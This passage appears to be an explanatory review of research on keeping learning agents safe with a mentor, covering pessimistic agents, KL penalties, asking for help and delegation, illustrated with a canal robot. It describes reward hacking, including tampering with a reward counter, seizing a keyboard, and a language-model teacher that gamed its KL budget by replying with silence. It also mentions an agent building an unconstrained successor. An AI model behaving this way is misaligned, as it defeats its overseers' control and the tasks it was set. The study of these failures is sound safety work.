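The weaker assumption becomes harder to use the longer the imitator runs, because the imitator keeps models that predict the mentor well, and a safe model may predict the mentor poorly. For example, a model that always stops at the edge would keep the robot dry, but if the operator usually steers back instead, the operator's answers will reduce that model's weight until the imitator drops it.

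## Can a reward-seeking agent be held to what the mentor's record supports?

An imitator aims only to match its mentor. If the operator always takes the long way round, a perfect copy does too. Developers who want an agent to outperform its mentor can use *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. That search might find strategies that appear nowhere in the operator's record, such as a short cut the operator never noticed. It might also find a way to raise the reward without delivering anything, such as tampering with the device that counts deliveries, which the record doesn't show either.

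Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that seeks reward but assumes the worst about events that have never happened. A more common approach penalises the agent for departing from a learned prediction of what the mentor would do, but this penalty can fail in novel states.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The pessimistic agent keeps a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. Every model has a weight, which the agent updates after each step, whoever chose the action. The *value* of a policy in a world-model is its expected future reward there, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

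1. It takes models from the top of the ranking by weight until their combined weight exceeds β, a number just below 1 that the developer chooses.
2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of these models.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. It either follows that policy or lets the mentor act.

Suppose the canal robot could save time by cutting across a grass bank, and it has three world-models.

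| World-model | Weight | Value of the path | Value of the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grass is firm | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The grass is slippery and the robot falls in | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The grass is firm and the path is blocked ahead | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With β = 0.95, the robot considers the first two models. The short cut's worst value is 0 and the path's is 0.6, so the robot stays on the path. A robot that averaged over all three models would value the short cut at about 0.74 and the path at about 0.59, so it would cut across the grass and accept an 8% chance of falling in. A pessimistic robot with β = 0.85 would do the same, because it would consider only the first model.

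To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the agent defers with probability 10%. It also defers whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

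Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of a query approaches zero. The proof gives no rate for either. On the canal, if the operator crosses the grass safely several times, the robot gives less weight to the slippery model and starts using the short cut itself.

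### A copy of the world that no past data can rule out

The safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*. An event here is anything that an action can cause and that a program could recognise from the history so far, such as driving onto the lock gate. For each such event, the agent's list includes a world identical to the true one except that reward stops forever once the event occurs.

Until the event occurs, the copy and the true world make identical predictions. Evidence therefore changes both weights by the same factor, and the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true world's. The rest of the proof has four steps:

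1. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. A copy that weighs more than 1 − β must therefore be among the models it considers.
2. While the agent considers the copy, any policy that starts by causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a policy with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.
3. The agent can therefore cause the event only if the copy's weight falls to 1 − β or less, which requires the true world's weight to fall to (1 − β)/*c* or less.
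4. The true world starts with weight *w*. As with the imitator's true model, the chance that its weight ever falls by a factor of *K* is at most 1/*K*. Here *K* = *cw*/(1 − β).

The probability that the agent itself ever causes the first occurrence is therefore at most

(1 − β) / (*cw*).

With *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, keeping the risk below 5% requires 1 − β = 5 × 10^−7, so the agent has to consider models covering 99.99995% of its belief. Reducing it to one in a million requires 1 − β = 10^−11.

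The developer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as the list of world-models includes the copy. In an online summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen uses the example "everyone is probably about to be dead." Nobody can write a precise test for that event, but the theorem requires only an upper limit on how much computation a test would take.

### What this much caution costs

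The required β depends heavily on how complicated the event is. If each bit of description halves a model's weight, *c* = 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about ten bits to describe, which is very little. For an event that takes 100 bits, *c* is about 8 × 10^−31, and the same 5% limit requires 1 − β to be about 4 × 10^−34. A long period of mentor-led driving would raise *w*, as a long recording does for the imitator, but it wouldn't change *c*, because nothing recorded before the event can distinguish the copy from the true world.

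Delayed harm is more complicated to describe than immediate harm. The theorem covers an action that puts the robot in the water at once. If the robot parks on a slope and slides in overnight, the relevant event is "taking an action that will probably lead to a fall". Recognising this event may take far more computation, and Cohen notes that the event may lie outside the class the agent can handle.

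The proof applies to good and bad events alike. A robot that has never crossed a footbridge will tend not to cross it, even if the bridge is safe and saves ten minutes. One commenter on the summary observed that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If a child fell into the canal, for example, the robot might have to wait for the operator before trying anything it had never done.

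Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could still outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But 99% is far below the 99.99995% in the example above. Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident it was safe. Such an agent would also need more observations before acting, and computing its choices is feasible only with very simple world-models.

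Some protection may come at much lower levels of pessimism (β). Suppose two world-models fit the past equally well, but one ties reward to the operators' satisfaction and the other to the keys pressed on a particular keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent that considers both would recognize that seizing it would earn little reward if satisfaction is what counts. In the online summary, Cohen guesses that this would require a much lower β than the theorem does, but the paper presents the argument only as motivation, not proof.

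### The mentor can still take the last step

The theorem limits only what the agent does. The operator may cause the event, on purpose or by mistake, and then it is no longer unprecedented. If a confused operator drives onto the lock gate once and reward continues, the evidence rules out the copy in which reward stops there, and the robot may later drive onto the gate by itself. "Driving onto the gate in ice" would still be unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so the guarantee needs a higher β to cover it.

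Cohen and Hutter also derive a corollary that they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches zero. This rules out only actions that the mentor has zero probability of taking. If an operator looking at wet grass would turn towards the water one time in a thousand, the corollary neither excludes that turn nor limits the robot to making it one time in a thousand. The imitator, by contrast, can at most double the mentor's probability in a single step. The corollary also requires a program that can identify which actions the mentor would never take. For a human mentor, that program would probably be very long, so *c* would be tiny.

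An example shows how far the agent can depart from the mentor's habits. At every step, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2, so its expected reward is 3/4 per step. The agent learns to do at least as well from every point onwards, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it must then choose heads more than half the time in the long run. Strict alternation would not be enough, because if each step counts for 10% less than the one before, a sequence that starts with tails and then alternates has a weighted average reward of about 0.737, which is below the mentor's 0.75.

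Suppose an observer compares two explanations of the choices, a fair coin and a coin slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure of the bias. With the pessimistic agent, the observer becomes 99% sure of it with probability 1, however high β is. This departure from the mentor's behavior is good here because heads gives more reward.

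The result is compatible with the theorem on unprecedented events. With a high enough β, the agent almost certainly does not make the choice that first takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor must make it. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to the threshold, and then one honest coin flip by the mentor takes the observer past it.

Something similar could happen beside the canal if the robot asks too late. Once every action leads to a fall, every worst-case value is zero, so the robot defers, and under the theorem the fall counts as caused by the mentor. The robot has some reason to avoid such positions, because its worst-case plans include the world in which reward stops after a fall. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same high probability, an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent for getting more reward. But distant falls barely affect its plans. If reward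 at each step counts for 10% less than at the step before, a fall 100 steps ahead lowers a plan's value by at most 0.00003.

### Penalising departures from a predicted mentor

Language models usually learn to predict human text before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can then subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained agent departs from the original predictor. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which for a single choice is

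Σ P_agent(a) × log[P_agent(a) / P_predictor(a)],

summed over the possible actions *a*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an action to which the predictor gives probability 1/1,000 pays about 6.9 nats. If the predictor gives the action probability zero, the penalty is infinite. With a perfect copy of the mentor as the predictor, a finite penalty would therefore exclude everything the mentor would never do.

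A penalty measured against a learned predictor is less strict than one measured against the real operator. Suppose the operator would never steer towards the water from the wet edge, but the predictor has no data from there and gives that action a probability of 1%. A robot that steers towards the water 1% of the time incurs no penalty, and one that always does so incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats. Both penalties would be infinite if measured against the real operator.

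More recordings don't remove this problem. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of the mentor. For each model, it also considers a variant that acts identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns near-maximal reward. Recordings from before the event cannot distinguish the two. The pessimistic agent's safety proof uses the same construction, but its variant is a world in which the event ends all reward, which makes the agent cautious. A variant mentor who starts chasing reward instead gives the agent a way to do the same with little penalty.

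If the variant takes Δ more bits to describe, it has 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for the event and then behaves like the variant incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. Most of the penalty comes at the start, because the predictor treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the mentor. After a few reward-chasing actions, it assigns a higher probability to more of them. If Δ is 30, the total is about 21 nats. Over a million actions, that is 0.00002 nats each, which would barely raise an average penalty per action.

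Δ has to be large enough to cover descriptions of the event and the reward, plus a number that depends on how well the predictor has done so far. More training data raises this total only because fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the next one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

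The result matters in practice only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, as it would if taking control of the reward system were the surest way to keep reward high. The second is that real predictors, like the ideal one, are slow to rule out simple behaviour.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested the second assumption in 2024 on Mixtral, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation while the original model played the student. The reward was a small classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of subtracting a penalty from its reward.

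The agent learned to say nothing as the teacher, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget to establish this pattern and little more to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the transcript. With 10 nats, it managed only a partial version of this behavior.

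With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty something to which the predictor gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence. Another language model, used to compare transcripts, chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, empty replies stayed about equally common with 10 nats and became more common with 20.

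This is good evidence that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor hasn't ruled out. It is weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole, because the agents did not wait for an unprecedented event, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns, and the only harm was a teacher being rude.

Cohen and colleagues reported that all leading language models used the penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that some recent work, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omits it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical. It warns that training without any constraint often produces incoherent text, while a penalty tied to a fixed model can limit useful changes. Dropping the penalty removes its false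 reassurance, but also whatever protection it gave in familiar states.

### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose instead to measure departures from the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any retained mentor model assigns to it. They summarise the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If one retained model assigns zero probability to steering towards the water, no agent with a finite penalty can steer that way.

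As long as the imitator retains the true model, an agent that stays within a penalty budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the real mentor. This is because the imitator's probability for every action is at most the mentor's, and these probabilities are in the penalty's denominator, so the penalty measured against the imitator is at least as large as the penalty measured against the mentor. Like the imitator, the agent must be free to stop and ask when the budget allows no action.

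This again requires the imitator's assumption that the true mentor is on the list. It also doesn't solve the problem of a mentor who makes rare mistakes. If the operator would steer into the canal on one trip in 22,000, a 10-nat budget for the trip permits a robot that does so every time. The researchers could not test the proposal because nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator.

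In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. The first commenter doubted this, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, since they expect their approach to limit superhuman performance. The commenter's examples also have results that are easy to judge, which may not be true of a plan with delayed side effects.

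### Handcuffs made of high rewards

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the pessimistic agent. Their agent averages over all its world-models instead of searching for a worst case. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. The agent learns from experience to expect good rewards in familiar situations. After an unprecedented event, it can't rule out receiving −*L* forever, and it could gain too little to make up for that risk.

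The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or below. If it assigns probability *q* to a permanent reward of −*L*, that value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. For *q* = 0.001, *L* = 1,999 is enough to trigger the handover. The agent also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to learn strategies it would never risk trying on its own.

If *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, whereas the 2020 agent can fail with a probability that depends on *w*. The new result also covers repeated events. If *L* is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must cause the event 36 times before the agent can, so a single slip by an operator no longer removes the protection.

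Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that, in the first *T* steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects fall noticeably short of the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3). But the constants can be enormous. Ignoring *C*, *L* must be about a billion for a 30-bit event. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before and *w* = 0.01, the limit on the expected number of safety handovers is about 460 billion, which a robot making one decision per second would take nearly 15,000 years to reach.

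The new agent is still impossible to compute exactly, and it still avoids harmless novelty. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might then be unable to stop. The safety result is useful only if the mentors never cause the harmful event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this condition needs study, because each mentor inherits the consequences of other policies' earlier actions. For example, an operator who has never put a robot in the canal may still do so after taking over one that is already on the wet bank.

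## How often must the mentor be asked if new states keep appearing?

The cautious imitator and the pessimistic agent ask less over time because each answer helps narrow a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. But if the operator's answer in one place doesn't help the robot beside the canal choose correctly a few metres further on, the robot has to ask in every new place or guess. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that guessing can make catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

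### Ten thousand unrelated choices

In this model, each step has its own chance of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on the state and the action. Multiplying these chances over all *T* steps gives the probability that the agent survives the whole run. The agent never observes the chances. A robot that gets past a slippery spot knows that it didn't fall, but not whether the risk was 1% or zero, so it can learn only from the mentor what is safe.

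Suppose the robot works on a one-kilometre path. Each job puts it at a random point, where it has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The path is divided into *f* equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which side is perfectly safe. The other side is safe at the two ends of the section, but its risk rises to *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. The number *L* limits how quickly risk can change with distance, with the whole path counted as length 1. The operator knows the result of every toss.

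The robot learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another, so it is wrong about half the time in any section where it has never asked the mentor. The average risk of a wrong choice is *L*/(4*f*).

The proof needs a careful choice of *f*, the number of sections. With fewer sections than queries, the robot could stay safe by asking once in each section, but with as many sections as steps, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the total would stay at about *L*/8. Plaut and colleagues therefore use √(*QT*) sections, where *Q* is the expected number of queries.

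For a million steps, 100 queries and *L* = 1, that means 10,000 sections, each ten centimetres long. The robot asks nothing in at least 9,900 of them. It makes about 500,000 wrong choices with an average risk of one in 40,000, and these risks add up to about 12.5. Its chance of surviving is therefore about e^−12.5, or four in a million, whereas the operator would certainly have survived.

The general theorem measures regret as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of surviving minus the logarithm of the agent's. In the worst case, this regret is at least proportional to

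*L* × √(*T*/(*Q* + 1)).

If the query rate *Q*/*T* falls to zero as runs get longer, the regret grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. The theorem does not apply to an agent that keeps asking at a fixed rate forever, but then the operator's workload never declines.

Advice coverage is perfect in this example, since the operator always answers at once and is always right. The dangers never change, and the states arrive at random rather than in an order designed to trick the robot. The problem is hard because there are far more separate questions than queries. This result doesn't conflict with the cautious imitator's theorem, because the theorem depends on the true model's starting weight. If every pattern of 10,000 coin tosses starts with equal weight, that weight is 2^−10,000.

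### What makes an answer reusable

Plaut and colleagues rescue the agent with two assumptions. They call one of them *local generalization*. Write μ(*x*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in state *x*, and π(*x*) for the mentor's action there. For any two states *x* and *x*′, the assumption is that

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

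In a new state, the mentor's action from a nearby state is almost as safe as the action the mentor would choose for the new state. If *L* is 0.01 per metre, reusing an action from half a metre away reduces safety by at most half a percentage point.

The distance doesn't have to be physical. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore. A similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart. Similarly, it has to place a robot with a wheel just inside the path's edge far from one with a wheel just over it, even though the two are physically close. The agent doesn't need to know *L* or how the measure works, but it needs correct distances to earlier states, which current novelty detectors don't reliably provide.

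Local generalization alone is not enough, because the path with 10,000 coin tosses satisfies it. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the robot might know that the operator passes obstacles on the left up to some point on the path and on the right after it, but not know where that point is.

A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states on which the policies in a class can produce every possible combination of actions. The switching rule has VC dimension 1, because no rule of this form goes right at an earlier point and left at a later one. The coin-toss path has VC dimension *f*, because every combination is possible, and *f* grows without limit as runs get longer.

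Even a switching rule can be hard to learn if the states arrive in the worst possible order. An adversary could put each new obstacle in the middle of the stretch where the switch might still be, and arrange for the robot's guess to be wrong. After 20 wrong guesses the stretch is only about a millimetre long, but the adversary can always halve it again. The theorem therefore needs one of two further conditions:

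- **A limit on forced mistakes.** The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner.
- **Spread-out states.** The class has a finite VC dimension, and no group of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely to come next as under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.1, the chance that the next obstacle falls in any particular metre of the path is at most 1%, so obstacles rarely land in a short stretch of doubt.

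Random jobs spread the robot's states out well, but continuous driving doesn't. If physics determines the robot's next position to within ten centimetres on a one-kilometre path, σ is at most 0.0001 relative to the uniform distribution, so the 1/σ in the bounds is at least 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that a learnable class and spread-out states are not enough without local generalization. A good learner still makes a few mistakes, and without some limit on the harm each one does, a few may be enough to lose the robot.

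### One step of the algorithm

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues spell out a complete algorithm for two actions. The developer first makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights. The agent also keeps a file of the mentor's answers, which starts empty. At each step, the agent does the following:

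1. It chooses a tentative action at random. The probability of each action is the combined weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It looks in the file for the nearest state in which the mentor chose *that same action*.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or if there isn't one, the agent asks the mentor. It takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the action to the file.
4. Otherwise, it takes the tentative action.
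5. In either case, with probability *k*/*T*, it also checks its policies against the mentor's action for this state. It multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees by about 0.37 and then rescales all the weights.

Suppose the robot is 40.3 metres along the path, its tentative action is "left", and ε is half a metre. The file contains "right" at 40.2 metres and "left" at 37 metres. The nearest "left" is 3.3 metres away, so the robot asks. A test that measured only the distance to the nearest recorded state would have counted this spot as familiar, because the "right" answer is only ten centimetres away.

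The random checks deal with mistakes that the file can't prevent. Near the point where the operator switches sides, the file may contain both "left" and "right" within half a metre, so the robot can take either action without asking. The robot would then learn which policies are wrong only from a random check.

If the mentor's answer to a random check in a familiar state differs from the tentative action, the algorithm still takes the tentative action and uses the answer only to adjust the weights. This keeps the learning part within standard theory, but a real robot should presumably do what the operator has just told it.

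The safety guarantee comes from multiplying two limits. In a familiar state, the mentor chose the same action within a distance of ε, so a mistake adds at most *L*ε to the risk. The number of mistakes is also limited. For a class with Littlestone dimension *d*, a good learner needs at most *d* corrections. Each mistake has a probability of *k*/*T* of being one that a random check catches, so the expected number of mistakes is at most *dT*/*k*. The total extra risk is therefore at most

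*L*ε × *dT*/*k*.

If the class has only a finite VC dimension, *d* log *k* + 1/σ replaces *d*, up to a constant.

To run the algorithm, the robot would have to consult every policy on a list at every step. By a standard result that Plaut and colleagues use, about 10^76 policies are enough for a class with VC dimension 10 and a million steps. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

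### The price of covering space

A state has *n* dimensions if it takes *n* numbers to describe it. Plaut and colleagues set *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) and ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)). The total number of queries then grows no faster than *k*, ignoring constants. The table applies this to a run of a million steps, with distances scaled so that no two states are more than 1 apart.

| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Random checks | Queries in unfamiliar states | Limit on extra risk |
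|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 × *Ld* |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 × *Ld* |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 285,000 | 0.53 × *Ld* |

Placing a mentor's answer every 0.1 along a line of length 1 takes about ten answers. The same spacing takes about 100 in a square and about ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube. An agent with a million steps can't collect that many, so it has to rely on answers from further away, and each mistake may then do more harm. To compensate, it has to make fewer mistakes, which requires more random checks.

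The proof limits the number of queries in unfamiliar states by considering two cases. If the mentor's answer agrees with the tentative action, the new state must be more than ε from every state in the file with the same answer, and only a limited number of such states fit in the space. If the answer disagrees, the query counts towards the learner's mistakes, whose number is already limited.

The ten-dimensional figure of 285,000 leaves out a constant factor of more than 1,000 from the packing argument. With that factor included, the proof doesn't rule out a query at every one of a million steps. In one dimension, the factor is only about 1.5 for each action.

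The query rate eventually falls, in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). If *n* = 1, again ignoring constants, it reaches one query per 100 steps in a run of 10^8 steps, or about three years at one decision per second. If *n* = 10, the run has to last 10^44 steps. Ten numbers would barely describe the robot's position, motion and surroundings, and a camera image contains many thousands. A method that reduced an image to a few relevant numbers would help a great deal, provided that it kept the information about the water.

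On the one-kilometre path, a risk that changes by 0.01 per metre corresponds to *L* = 10. With *n* = 1 and *d* = 1, the settings in the table then allow an extra risk of up to 32%, which is far too high. A developer can lower this limit on extra risk to 1% by reducing ε from one metre to ten centimetres and having the robot make 100,000 random checks, but the robot then makes roughly 110,000 queries instead of 33,000.

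The limit on total risk gets smaller as *T* increases, even though a robot can't undo risks it has already taken. This happens because ε depends on the planned length of the run, so a robot set up for a longer run requires closer precedents from the start.

All these figures assume that the agent begins with an empty file. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of demonstrations would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could improve the bounds significantly, but they have not proved this. The developer could put recordings of the operator's driving into the file before the first trip and use them to reduce the weights of policies that don't match how the operator drove.

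How many questions this saves depends on which states the demonstrations cover. After weeks of recorded driving down the middle, the robot would rarely need to ask there. It would still ask the first time it reached the edge, as long as its distance measure distinguished the edge from the middle.

### From staying dry to delivering parcels

The 2025 result concerns only survival, and it compares the robot with the operator in the states the *robot* reaches. If the robot has driven onto a bank from which even the operator would slide into the water, the slide itself adds no regret.

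The 2026 paper removes both limitations. The agent's actions now determine which states it reaches, some mistakes are irreversible and nobody resets it. Regret is again the gap in total reward between two separate runs. The same algorithm works without changes. Its regret is at most proportional to

*L* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ),

where the 1/σ term drops out if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The average regret per step and the query rate therefore both approach zero as *T* grows. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states.

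The proof splits regret into one part due to worse states and another due to worse actions. If the robot falls into the canal early, most of its regret comes from the states it is in afterwards.

To limit the damage from worse states, the proof assumes that local generalization also applies to the probabilities of the possible next states. A mistake in a familiar state then changes those probabilities by at most *L*ε. Over all the expected mistakes, these changes add up to at most *r*, the limit on extra risk in the table. At any later time, the robot's chance of being in a given group of states therefore differs from the operator's by at most *r*. Each step earns at most 1, so worse states reduce the total reward by at most *rT* over the whole run. With *n* = 1, *L* = 1 and *d* = 1, that is about 3.2% of the highest possible reward for a million steps.

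This version of local generalization is much more demanding. Suppose the operator passes a bollard on the left from one position and on the right from another a centimetre away. Both ways are equally safe, so the assumption about survival holds. But they lead to different places, so the assumption about next states fails unless *L* is very large or the distance measure places the two positions far apart. If each action has a certain and distinct result, any two states in which the operator acts differently must be at least 1/*L* apart. A distance measure with this property would already contain much of what the operator knows.

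### What other guarantees ask of the mentor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning needs a mentor who avoids every trap and sometimes takes a best action. With such a mentor, the agent's performance approaches that of the best possible policy, even if the mentor's own performance never does.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible mentor. At regular intervals, it samples one according to their current probabilities and adopts the best policy for that environment. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable, and before each action it checks all those that remain. If the mentor would never take that action in the current state under even one of them, the agent lets the mentor act instead. Otherwise it acts alone, because any action a trap-avoiding mentor might take must be safe.

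Suppose a robot has two remaining hypotheses, one in which the operator sometimes uses a footbridge and one in which the operator never does. If the robot's plan includes crossing the bridge, it hands control to the operator. Once the operator has crossed, the robot can rule out the second hypothesis and use the bridge by itself.

The mentor can be quite poor at the task. If five routes are all safe and the operator picks among them at random, a robot that always defers gets only average results, but Kosoy's agent can learn which route is best and keep using it.

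Kosoy measures task length by *H* = 1/(1 − γ), where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. The number of delegations grows as *H*^(1/4), and the average regret shrinks as *H*^(−1/4). If *H* were a million, that would mean about 32 delegations and a regret of 3%, ignoring constants. But the constants rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who has a 1% chance of taking a best action, *H* has to exceed about 7 × 10^20 before the regret bound is lower than the worst possible regret, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1.

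The theorem also depends on the operator never turning towards the water. If the operator does so once by mistake and the robot happens to stay dry, the agent will conclude that the turn is safe. The theorem covers only a finite number of states, so new ones eventually stop appearing.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and receives a *rollout*, a record of what happens under that policy. A developer with an accurate simulator or some spare robots could provide this without knowing how to do the task well. In a large class of environments with irreversible mistakes, the regret grows as √*T* and the number of rollout steps as log *T*. When *T* is a million, these are 1,000 and about 14, again ignoring constants. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that the bounds depend on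 how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to *T*.

| Guarantee | What the mentor must do | What the mentor need not do | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow one fixed policy from a known class, with actions that carry over to nearby states | Act safely or earn much reward | Infinite |
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap and sometimes take a best action | Do well on average | Finite |
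| Maillard and colleagues | Show the results of a policy that the agent specifies | Know a good policy | Finite |

A canal operator fits none of these descriptions exactly. Plaut and colleagues' "fixed policy" means the operator always gives the same answer in the same state, which a tired or distracted person may not do. Kosoy's mentor can vary its answers but can never make a fatal mistake. To use rollouts, the developer would have to know what happens on the wet bank, perhaps by letting cheaper robots slide into the water.

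### As safe as the mentor

Plaut and colleagues don't have to assume that the mentor is safe, but only because their bounds are relative to whatever the mentor does. A robot with zero regret would have a 99% chance of getting through a million steps only if the operator's own risk of losing it were at most about one in 100 million per step. Kosoy's guarantee avoids this dependence only by assuming that the mentor never falls into a trap.

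The 2025 theorem requires the mentor's chance of safety to stay above some positive minimum at every step, but that minimum could be very low. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They write that perhaps people should avoid an application if no such mentor exists for it.

They also want agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person might after food poisoning. Their current model doesn't allow for this. In it, a robot that nearly slides into the canal learns nothing from the near miss unless it also asks the operator.

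It would be hard to establish that the operator is safe enough to be that mentor. At one decision per second, an operator with a one-in-100-million risk of an accident per decision would have one about every three years of continuous driving. After a few weeks without an accident, we couldn't tell that operator from one who is ten times as dangerous.

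## What happens when the agent does not notice that a state is new?

Even a mentor who is always available and never wrong can't help an agent that doesn't ask. The agents described so far decide when to ask by using a test, such as measuring the distance to earlier answers or checking whether several models disagree. If the test finds nothing unusual in a dangerous new state, the agent acts as it would in a familiar one.

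### Three ways to miss a new state

Plaut and colleagues use X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm to discuss local generalization. Suppose a program sorts such spots into "ignore" and "biopsy" and can ask a radiologist about any of them. It already has the answer "ignore" for the 3 mm spot.

If the program compares spots by size alone, these two are 0.1 mm apart. With a threshold of 0.5 mm, it reuses the old answer without asking. Suppose that ignoring a spot is safe up to 3 mm and carries a 20% risk of disaster above that. Local generalization then holds for this pair only if *L* is at least 0.2/0.1 = 2 per millimetre. With *L* = 2, the bound allows an answer reused from 0.5 mm away to add up to 100% risk, so the guarantee is empty. For spots of 3 mm and 3.001 mm, *L* would have to be at least 200. Designing a better measure of similarity requires knowing that the risk changes at 3 mm. Plaut's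 *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* leaves open whether standard novelty detectors compute a suitable kind of similarity.

A program that asks for help when several neural networks disagree can fail for a different reason. Suppose all its networks learned from one hospital's scans, in which every dangerous spot happened to have a bright rim. At a second hospital, a dangerous spot has no rim, and all the networks choose "ignore", so the program doesn't ask. Plaut cites a study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. When all the networks make the same mistake, the cautious imitator's assumption of realizability fails, because none of them follows the radiologist's actual rule.

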